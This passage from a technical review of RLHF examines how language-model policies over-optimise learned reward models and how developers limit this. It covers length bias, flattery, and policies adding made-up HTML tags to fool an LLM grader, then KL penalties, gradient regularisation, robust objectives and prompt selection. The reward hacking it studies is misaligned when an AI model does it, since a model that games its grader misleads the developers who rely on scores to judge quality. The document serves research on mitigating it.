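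Suppose scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is perfect except for one kind of response, which it scores 1 when it deserves 0. If this kind makes up one in 10,000 of the training responses, √L is only 0.01 and the reward model looks excellent. If the policy then learns to give such responses half of the time, C becomes 50 and the average score exceeds the average quality by 0.5, the largest gap the bound allows. The policy's KL divergence from the training responses is only 3.9 nats.

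### Length, formatting and flattery

Length is the best-known case. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over instruction tuning in their experiments. Weaker models seem more prone to this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods, found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

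When a task has checkable answers, the damage from formatting can be measured exactly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. When a rule checked the answers, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 72.9%. When a small language model graded them from 1 to 5, accuracy fell to 1.9%, even though the grader could see the correct answer. In these runs, policies learned to add surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the grader to give high grades.

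Flattery can come from errors in the human labels, not just in the reward model. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. A reward model that predicted such labels perfectly would still reward flattery, so improving its accuracy alone can't remove the problem.

### The gold reward model experiment

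Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a reward model in place of people, as Razin and colleagues later did. Their "gold" standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's gold score throughout.

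They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for PPO, and R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

Here β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. For PPO, α was nearly the same for all sizes of proxy reward model, while β decreased smoothly with size, so larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

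The PPO curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β · d. The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8, and the gain is back to zero at 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because theory implied them. The PPO curve can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 (10 nats).

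More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by varying its coefficient, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. A run with a penalty stopped earlier on the same quality curve, which they call "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may depend on their settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults. PPO's own limits on each update also slow the drift from the initial policy, and those limits seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit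 penalty did, though they could not explain why.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The PPO formula also works well for policies trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted it to such policies, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in quality grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. This result comes from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that drifts by K nats can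 then gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The gain is also limited to about σ√(2 log M), because M comparisons are only enough to find the best of a limited number of responses. The useful KL budget therefore grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results show steeply diminishing returns without settling the exact formula. The experiment picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, with best-of-n going up to 8,192 responses, or 8 nats. Reinforcement learning uses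 far more KL divergence for the same gain, since many of its changes to the policy are unrelated to the reward, so this rule can't be used directly to set a budget for a REINFORCE run.

Later work gives less support to Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty does nothing beyond early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on general instructions and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. Adding the penalty still raised the final win rate from 44.2% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter policy, and by 4 to 6 points for two smaller ones, which suggests that it does more than early stopping. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they searched for the best penalty strength for each policy size and compared final results instead of quality at equal KL. The two findings could both be true if the penalty mainly helps a run reach a good point before quality starts to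 fall.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) showed that how much a policy can gain from reward-model errors alone while keeping its KL divergence small depends on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose a policy almost always answers as the reference policy does. With a small probability ε, it instead gives a response from a group that the reference policy produces with probability p and the reward model enormously overrates. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε · log(1/p). Making the group a million times rarer adds only 13.8 to log(1/p), so the policy can switch to extremely rare responses and keep the same bound by giving them slightly less often. The switch raises the average score only if the reward model's errors grow fast enough as responses get rarer.

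The table shows the gain in average score for a KL budget of 0.1 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error above t is 1/t². In the light-tailed case, errors follow a standard normal distribution.

| Rarity of the overrated group | How often the policy uses it | Gain with heavy-tailed errors | Gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.2% | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1 in a million | 0.7% | 14 | 0.04 |
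| 1 in a trillion | 0.4% | 7,200 | 0.03 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can raise its score without limit while more than 99% of its answers stay the same and quality hardly changes. No positive KL coefficient prevents this, because the score gained per nat of KL divergence eventually exceeds any fixed coefficient. When the errors are normally distributed, the gain per nat shrinks as the policy exploits them further.

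A general inequality shows where the line runs. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to relate reward error to drift:

E[|e|] ≤ (KL + log E_ref[exp(λ|e|)])/λ, for any λ > 0.

The left side is the average error on the trained policy's responses, and E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. A small KL divergence therefore keeps the average error small, provided that the exponential average is finite. For heavy-tailed errors, the exponential average is infinite for every λ, so the inequality does not limit the average error.

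Kwa and colleagues tested real reward models by using an optimisation method to search for high-scoring texts, and found tails consistent with light-tailed errors. The RewardBench scores of NVIDIA's model also support this, since their long tail is at the bottom, and training does not push a policy toward low scores. But we can't infer how a model scores one-in-a-trillion texts from a few thousand responses, and other reward models could behave differently.

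Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving quality. In the gold reward model experiment, quality peaked and then fell, so the independence assumption must fail in practice. The catastrophic case shows that a KL penalty cannot guarantee good quality, but the ordinary decline comes from errors that grow as the policy moves away from text familiar to the reward model.

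The implementation can weaken the KL penalty further. Some programs clip the log-probability ratio of each response to limit noise, a practice that Tang and colleagues analyse. With a limit of 10 nats and a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty cannot exceed 0.5 points, even for a response whose log-probability has risen by 140 nats and whose unclipped penalty would be 7 points.

### Remedies that change the score

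The simplest remedy is to bound the score, either by clipping it at a maximum or by passing its difference from a typical score through the sigmoid function σ. With the sigmoid, a response 3 points above typical gets 0.95 and one 7 points above gets 0.999, so the policy gains little from the extra four points. If scores span a range B, the average score can rise by at most B · √(KL/2), which rules out the catastrophic case. However, the policy also learns little from real differences between very good answers. Bounding doesn't correct wrong rankings either, so the policy can still drift towards moderately overrated text.

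Ensembles average the scores of several reward models, sometimes subtracting a penalty for disagreement. If three models score one response 5, 1 and 0 and another 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, both average 2, but the penalty lowers mainly the first. Ensembles help only with errors that the models don't share. If all the models learned from the same comparisons that longer is better, they will all score an overlong answer too high. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues described below, both kinds of ensemble reached lower peak quality than plain PPO or GRPO.

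Running several reward models also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models that started from the same network, so only the averaged model has to run during language model training.

A length correction subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward. This changes which policies do best at a given KL divergence, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A plausible reason is that the correction addresses only one known error in the reward, and the policy can still exploit the others.

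### Changing the update: gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues steer the policy away from regions where the score changes sharply, without altering the score itself. They argue that if a tiny change to an answer makes its score jump, the jump is probably an error, because real quality seldom changes so abruptly. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises the expected score minus a multiple of the squared size of its gradient.

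1. Compute the usual REINFORCE gradient g₁ from a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights temporarily a short distance ε along g₁.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, with the same responses and scores.
4. Return to the original weights and update along g₁ minus a multiple of (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The correction shortens the step when the slope gets steeper in the direction of the update, because g₂ is then larger than g₁, and lengthens it when the slope levels off. The method needs no reference policy and adds little time. In one set-up, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

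The table gives results for Qwen2.5 policies. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it shows the win rate against reference answers. For GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the formatting example, it shows true accuracy after training against the language-model judge.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | KL penalty with reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
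|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. The mathematics results are more convincing because a rule-based check measured true accuracy. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so those win rates cannot reveal errors in its preferences. When the researchers repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment with reward models of different accuracy, gradient regularisation had the largest advantage with the less accurate ones, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

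The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. It assumes actions that vary continuously and a true reward that changes smoothly with them, whereas text is discrete and one wrong digit can spoil a solution. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward model may overrate a broad region of similar answers. In such a region the gradient would be small, and the method could steer the policy towards the error. Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns slowly when its gradient is small, so applying the method too strongly should also slow useful learning.

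Resetting the reference is in theory equivalent to using a smaller KL coefficient. In their experiments on a summarisation task with a gold reward model, however, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no value of the coefficient matched this with a fixed reference. Since the optimal policies are the same, the difference must come from the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the gradient shrank. In the runs against the judge, a growing gradient coincided with the start of exploitation, so gradient size is a warning sign that takes little compute to track.

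### Changing the objective: robust optimisation

Wang and colleagues assume that the scores are wrong by an unknown amount. For each prompt, they imagine an opponent who may alter the scores of the possible responses by a total of δ points. A standard robust method would choose the policy with the best average score under the worst alteration. They instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the same altered scores.

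Take three responses with scores of 3, 2 and 0, and let δ = 2. Ordinary training without a penalty learns to always give the first response. If the opponent raises the second response's score to 4, that policy's regret is 1. The regret-minimising policy gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%, which keeps its regret to at most 0.75. The standard robust method splits its answers evenly between the first two responses. It hedges more because it guards against any low score, even when no other policy would have done better.

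A language model has too many possible responses for this calculation, so the practical algorithm adds a bonus to the scores that GRPO uses. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, and δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The algorithm has no separate KL penalty.

The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a small proxy reward model that agreed with a larger gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold score, averaged over five runs, as an improvement on the initial policy.

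| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret-robust, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Standard robust method | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

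The gain over GRPO is modest, and the simpler version of the method did worse than GRPO. The comparison also uses the gold model to find each method's peak, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. The researchers also recommend using a stronger reward model to tune the method's settings, but a developer who has one might do better to train on it. Even with the best method, the gold score rose little more than half as much as the proxy score.

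### Fresh labels

All the remedies so far use a reward model trained only on old responses. Collecting new preference labels on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model removes the mismatch between its training data and what the policy now writes. This lowers C in the bound by Tang and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each, the total gain is

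k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + β · d · log k.

At the distance where a single run peaks, its gain is β · d, so the extra term is log k times that gain. Two stages would gain 69% more than one, and four stages 139% more. These figures are calculated, not measured. They assume that every new reward model has the same α and β and that the distances add up, and the calculation must fail for very short stages. It suggests that developers should label in several rounds instead of spending the whole budget before training, especially since Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from more labels on one fixed model's responses.

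Fresh labels can't correct mistakes that the labellers themselves make. If people prefer flattery, each round will confirm it.

### REINFORCE and PPO at equal KL divergence

No published experiment appears to compare the true quality of REINFORCE and PPO policies at equal KL divergence. Wang and colleagues come closest by comparing GRPO with PPO, but GRPO is not plain REINFORCE, and they report each method at its own peak. GRPO reached a slightly higher gold score than PPO, with more drift and a larger gap between proxy and gold scores.

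Gao and colleagues advise against comparing optimisers at equal KL divergence, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither score nor quality. When they compared PPO and best-of-n sampling at equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike. REINFORCE and PPO both raise the same learned score, and both have over-optimised it in experiments, so switching between them is no substitute for the remedies above.

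## Choosing the training prompts

A reward model's errors harm the policy only when it misscores responses sampled during training, so the choice of prompts is another way to limit over-optimisation. It also affects how much the policy learns from each batch.

### What one prompt contributes

The leave-one-out gradient for a prompt is an average over all pairs of responses to it. Each pair contributes

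½ · (R_i − R_j) · [∇log π(y_i|x) − ∇log π(y_j|x)],

which moves probability from the response with the lower reward to the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the gap. If all the responses earn the same reward, every gap is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

When a learned reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, the gap between their scores is a difference in quality plus a difference in scoring error. Suppose a policy answers "What is the capital of France?" with four slightly different sentences that all name Paris. The answers are equally good, so their scores differ only by error, and the prompt adds little but noise to the batch. If the same policy writes wedding speeches that are sometimes moving and sometimes dull, most of the gap between two speeches' scores reflects quality, so the prompt is worth training on.

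Uninformative prompts are easy to recognise with a pass-or-fail checker because all responses to them get the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the share of usable prompts as the probability that a group's rewards are not all equal. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all k responses get the same reward with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k. For eight responses, this is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.95 or 0.05, and 92% at p = 0.99.

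Learned scores almost never tie, so by this definition nearly every prompt is usable. A filter for learned rewards has to estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from differences in response quality, which is impossible from the scores alone. Even the spread is hard to estimate from a few responses. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is 82% of the true variance with four responses and 37% with 16.

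### More prompts or more responses

A batch has m prompts with k responses each. Let V_b be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the expected gradient differs from one prompt to another, and V_w the variance among responses to the same prompt. Averaging over the batch gives

Var = V_b/m + V_w/(mk) = (k · V_b + V_w)/B, with B = mk.

For a fixed budget of B responses, only the first term depends on k, and it grows with k. Extra responses to the same prompt reduce only the noise within that prompt, while extra prompts reduce both kinds. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that one response per prompt is best, provided the baseline is fixed in advance. They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with verifiable rewards. Eight responses per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many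 prompts, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

In that test, eight extra responses per prompt supplied the baseline and did not count towards the budget. RLOO has to get its baseline from the batch itself, so it needs at least two responses per prompt. If rewards are only weakly related to the direction of each response's gradient, the noise in that baseline multiplies V_w by k/(k − 1). The best number of responses is then

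k = 1 + √(V_w/V_b).

The table gives the variance, multiplied by B, for a budget of 512 responses and V_w = 9. The values are illustrative.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Exact baseline, V_b = 1 | RLOO, V_b = 1 | RLOO, V_b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | 11 | 20 | 26 |
| 4 | 128 | 13 | 16 | 28 |
| 8 | 64 | 17 | 18.3 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 32 | 25 | 25.6 | 73.6 |

RLOO works best with four responses per prompt when the prompts are similar. When the prompts are more varied (V_b = 4), two responses are slightly better than four, and 16 are far worse.

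A batch-wide baseline, as in the basic version of REINFORCE++, allows one response per prompt but leaves the offsets between prompts in the advantages. If half of the variance in scores lies between prompts, V_w in effect doubles, and the first row would read 19 for V_b = 1. Half is a realistic share, since in *Poolwise* (2026) 26% to 55% of the variance still lay between prompts after the researchers removed the part of the scores they could predict from the text of the responses. On these numbers, one response per prompt with a batch-wide baseline is roughly as good as two to eight with RLOO, which fits the near-equal scores in the chat experiment by Hu and colleagues.

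Choi and colleagues try to get an accurate baseline from only two responses per prompt. A small linear model takes the policy's internal activations for one response, along with how uncertain the policy was about its tokens, and predicts the expected reward. The prediction is used as the baseline for the other response, so each baseline is independent of the response it is applied to. In the table, a perfect predictor would reduce the variance from 20 to 11. Choi and colleagues report better results than DAPO on six domains, all with verifiable rewards.

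Reading a long prompt takes computation too, but the policy reads it only once for all its responses. Tang and colleagues account for this and find that the optimal number of responses per prompt is (c_prompt/c_response)^(2/3), with a minimum of one, where c_prompt is the computation needed to read the prompt and c_response is the computation needed to write one response. If a policy summarises long reports and reading a report takes eight times as much computation as writing a summary, the optimum is four. Most chat prompts are short, so the formula gives one response for them. The formula minimises a bound on the error in the estimated objective, not in its gradient, so it is only a rough guide for training.

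### Discarding all-right and all-wrong groups

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a method they call Reinforce-Rej, which discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. They drew prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems, 1,024 at a time, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

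| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

In separate tests of each part on the Llama model, discarding the groups whose answers were all wrong produced most of the gain in reward. Discarding only the groups whose answers were all right had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation.

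The lack of a baseline explains much of this. Without one, every response in an all-wrong group has a weight of −1, so the update makes all of them less likely without identifying a better one. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 81% of its four-response groups are all wrong. Discarding these groups removes that noise. On average, the problem's gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 57% of its former size.

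With RLOO or GRPO, the responses in those groups already have an advantage of zero, so discarding them only makes room in the batch for more useful prompts. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO does well because it implicitly filters out these groups, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. REINFORCE with the group mean subtracted also gives these groups an advantage of zero, yet it did not improve the reward and drifted further from the initial policy.

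A program can identify a group as uninformative only after generating it, and much of the later work tries to avoid this wasted computation. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes methods that generate responses for too many prompts and keep the useful ones, as DAPO does, from methods that predict each prompt's difficulty. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) generates a few pilot responses and uses the rest of the budget for prompts whose success rate falls in a chosen range. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first selects prompts using their history of tied groups and the policy's past uncertainty about them, then checks these candidates with the current policy.

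Such filters also produce a curriculum, because the set of useful prompts changes as the policy improves. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half, but not all, of the responses are wrong, and permanently drops any prompt that the policy gets right more than 80% of the time. Hard problems enter the training set once the policy occasionally solves them. This filtering worked better than only dropping tied groups.

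These success-rate thresholds can't be applied directly to a learned reward. For example, a Bradley–Terry model may score every response to a prompt around −15 even when all of them are excellent.

### Selecting prompts with a learned reward

The most detailed experiment on prompt selection for RLHF is in ByteDance's *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers added five million new prompts to an original set of one million, but this did not improve PPO's results. Their generative reward model scored each response against a reference answer from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, even though the references were either correct solutions or the best of several earlier responses. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many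 were worse than the references and exploited the reward model. This was more common at higher scores.

They therefore normalised the scores within each domain, kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and added these to the original million. They call this method Pre-PPO. On the harder of their two test sets, it raised the overall score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. They had selected the prompts using a smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, so the selection carried over from one policy to another. In tests on the smaller model, keeping the lowest 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

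The gain is small, and a run with a random 10% of the new prompts would show how much of it depends on choosing prompts with low scores. The explanation is still plausible, because a very high score was usually a sign of error. The filter therefore removed prompts on which the policy would have learned to exploit the reward model.

The method needs scores that are comparable across prompts, and comparing responses with a reference answer makes them at least roughly so. With Bradley–Terry scores, the lowest-scoring prompts would be selected partly for their low offsets. *Poolwise* measured the correlation between a prompt's mean score and the mean human rating of its responses. It was 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, a set of assistant-style prompts, and only 0.08 to 0.24 on Reddit posts, so mean scores explained 16% to 34% of the variance in mean ratings on HelpSteer and at most 6% on Reddit. A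 developer with a Bradley–Terry model could subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt to cancel the offset.

Selecting prompts by the spread of their scores avoids the offset. Razin and colleagues showed that a policy learns slowly where the spread is small, which suggests keeping the prompts with the largest spread, but scoring errors also widen the spread. *ExGRPO* (2025), a method designed for verifiable rewards, favours prompts of medium difficulty. Its extension to learned rewards instead favours prompts with a moderate spread of scores. Its developers tested this extension on 7,000 chat prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Skywork reward model, and describe the results as preliminary.

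*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) offers a better way to estimate whether a difference in reward scores is real. Its reward model predicts a standard deviation along with each score. The paper uses these predictions to choose responses, not training prompts. Lowering the scores of uncertain responses made best-of-n selection more reliable, as judged by a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The same predictions could filter prompts. If the scores for one prompt span three points and the predicted standard deviation is 0.2, the differences are probably real, but if it is 2, they could easily be noise. The filter would still miss errors that the model makes confidently, such as a consistent preference for length.

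*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 small networks on a shared reward model. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses, and the program picks the pair the ensemble disagrees on most. It then asks a simulated human which response is better and retrains the reward model on the answer. When the reward model cannot rank a prompt's responses, the prompt is good for collecting a new label, even though it is poor for updating the policy.

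Shen and colleagues also found that the number of edits needed to turn one response into another can indicate whether the difference in their scores is reliable. On tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing, their reward model gave meaningfully different scores only when the responses differed a lot. When it had a correct answer for reference, it could also separate responses that differed by a few edits. Score differences between near-identical responses to an open-ended prompt are therefore likely to be mostly noise.

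They also used this to decide the order of training. They trained first on programming prompts, which unit tests can check, then added mathematics and finally everything else. Scores on tasks with automatic checks kept rising throughout training, while scores on open-ended tasks peaked at about 2,100 steps and then fell. Starting the open-ended tasks later gives the policy less time to exploit the weaker reward. For the large model, adding this order to Pre-PPO raised the programming score from 49.5 to 50.7, but the overall score only from 35.1 to 35.4. Human raters preferred the two methods combined to the original recipe, rating them 67.6 overall against 64.4 (p = 0.01).

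### How small a prompt set can be

A policy trained repeatedly on the same few prompts can memorise what earns a reward on them. In an extreme case, Hu and colleagues trained on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME. REINFORCE++ took 10 to 20 steps to learn a typical question, while GRPO took only a few.

The scores for success within 16 attempts on the 2025 questions, 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for REINFORCE++, may be a fraction and a percentage. The accompanying text treats both as percentages and describes GRPO as scoring almost zero with either one attempt or 16. Arithmetic allows either reading. The chance of success in 16 attempts is at most 16 times the chance in one, and 40.0 is exactly 16 times REINFORCE++'s single-attempt score of 2.5. For GRPO, 0.4 is 16 × 0.025, and 0.025 rounds to its single-attempt score of 0.0. If GRPO's two scores are percentages, it solved almost nothing. If they are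 fractions, they could be 2.5% and 40%, the same as REINFORCE++'s. A result exactly at the limit is also odd, because with 16 attempts per question the policy would have had to solve 12 questions exactly once each.

The response lengths make it more likely that the scores are percentages. GRPO's policy wrote 30 tokens on average and REINFORCE++'s wrote 425. Thirty tokens are too few to work through a competition problem, so GRPO's policy had probably memorised the answers. REINFORCE++ also did far better on its training questions than on new ones, so the experiment is good evidence that 30 prompts are too few, but weaker evidence about which algorithm handles so few prompts better. Xiong and colleagues left the 2024 AIME out of their tests because results on 30 problems were too noisy.

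A policy could still learn a high-scoring text for each open-ended prompt, even though these prompts have no single answer to memorise. The RLHF runs described in earlier sections used far larger sets, with 20,000 prompts for the chat experiment by Hu and colleagues and 31,000 for InstructGPT.

### Reusing the reward model's prompts

Developers can reuse the prompts on which annotators compared responses for the reward model. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their REINFORCE policy on these prompts, with four responses per prompt. The policy's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, so a few thousand reused prompts can produce a large gain on that benchmark. They didn't report a comparison run on new prompts.

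The argument for reuse is that the scores are more reliable there. Tang and colleagues split the factor C in their bound on reward error into a part for the change in the policy and a part for the change in prompts. The second part is

C_prompt = √E[(ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))²],

where ρ is the distribution of training prompts, ρ_label is the distribution of labelled prompts, and the average is over the latter. With the same distribution, C_prompt is 1. If 10% of the labelled prompts were about programming and developers raise this to 50% for policy training, it becomes 1.7. If only 1% were about programming, it becomes 5. If none were, the bound no longer says anything.

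The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues provide some experimental support, since policies did worse with reward models that had seen only different prompts.

However, this argument applies equally to new prompts from the same source, which also have a C_prompt of 1 and cover a wider range of requests. Reusing the labelled prompts can also make the reward model look more accurate than it is on the policy's new responses, because an overfitted reward model may have learned details of the particular responses it was trained on. A sensible compromise is to add fresh prompts from the sources that supplied the labelled ones, and to collect new labels before adding a domain that was absent from the reward model's training data.

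### Domain mix, duplicates and test questions

With RLOO, a prompt's influence on the gradient grows with the spread of its responses' scores, so a domain's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the prompts. If scores typically vary by 3 points on programming prompts and by 0.5 on requests for advice, a programming prompt has about six times the influence. Dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its scores evens this out but, as described earlier, amplifies noise. Using one standard deviation for each domain instead would equalise the domains without enlarging the differences between responses that are about equally good. Developers can also change how many prompts each domain supplies, which is easier to monitor.

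Duplicate prompts shift the proportions of the training set unnoticed. If 500 of 1,000 prompts are copies of one request and the rest are distinct, that request has half of the weight in the objective. The effective number of prompts, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about four, so the set is about as informative a sample of what users ask as four distinct prompts. Exact copies are easy to remove, but prompts from one template, such as "Write a poem about" followed by different nouns, have a similar effect and are harder to find.

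When RLHF prompts overlap with an evaluation set, the policy can improve on those particular questions more than on others like them. This can happen even though the prompts come without answers, because the policy receives a score for each attempt. *Beyond Variance* (2026), which trains on only two selected problems at a time, took one of its training problems from the 2025 AIME and removed that problem from the test set.

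Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score also makes the result look better than it is, even if no test prompt appears in training. Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints partly by their scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and then reported MT-Bench as one of their three results. Shen and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 4,000 and kept the best of about 40, so its high score may have been partly luck. They selected checkpoints this way for both methods, so the comparison is still fair. They also tested the chosen checkpoints on a second set of questions, which partly overlapped with the first.

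## What PPO adds to REINFORCE, and what it costs

Plain REINFORCE gives every token of a response the same advantage and uses each batch of responses for one update. PPO uses a value network to compute a separate advantage for each token, and it limits the updates through clipping so that developers can use each batch several times. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where the policy starts out untrained. An instruction-tuned language model can already follow instructions, so it may not need the same protection from bad updates.

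### The value network

The value network V takes a prompt and the beginning of a response, and predicts how much shaped reward is still to come if the current policy generates the rest. Like the reward model, it is usually another copy of the language model with a linear head, but it makes a prediction at every token instead of only at the last one.

The value network learns by ordinary regression. After the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it, the program calculates how much reward followed each token. It then adjusts the value network to reduce the squared difference between that amount and the network's prediction. The correct predictions change whenever the policy does, so this training has to continue throughout the run, while the reward model stays frozen.

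Lambert says the value network's starting weights can greatly affect performance. InstructGPT and Tülu 3 both started the value network as a copy of the reward model. Other developers add a head with random weights to the instruction-tuned model. A random head's first predictions are near 0, so if the reward model's scores lie around −15, every response looks far worse than expected and the first updates would make all of them less likely. Many PPO programs prevent this by subtracting the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the batch's advantages.

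The value network also adds settings, such as the weight of its loss and an optional limit on how far its predictions may move in one batch. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe PPO for language models as sensitive to its settings and hard to scale, because training has to coordinate four models. They recommend watching response length and KL divergence during a run, which they consider better signs of instability than the reward and the losses.

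### Generalised advantage estimation

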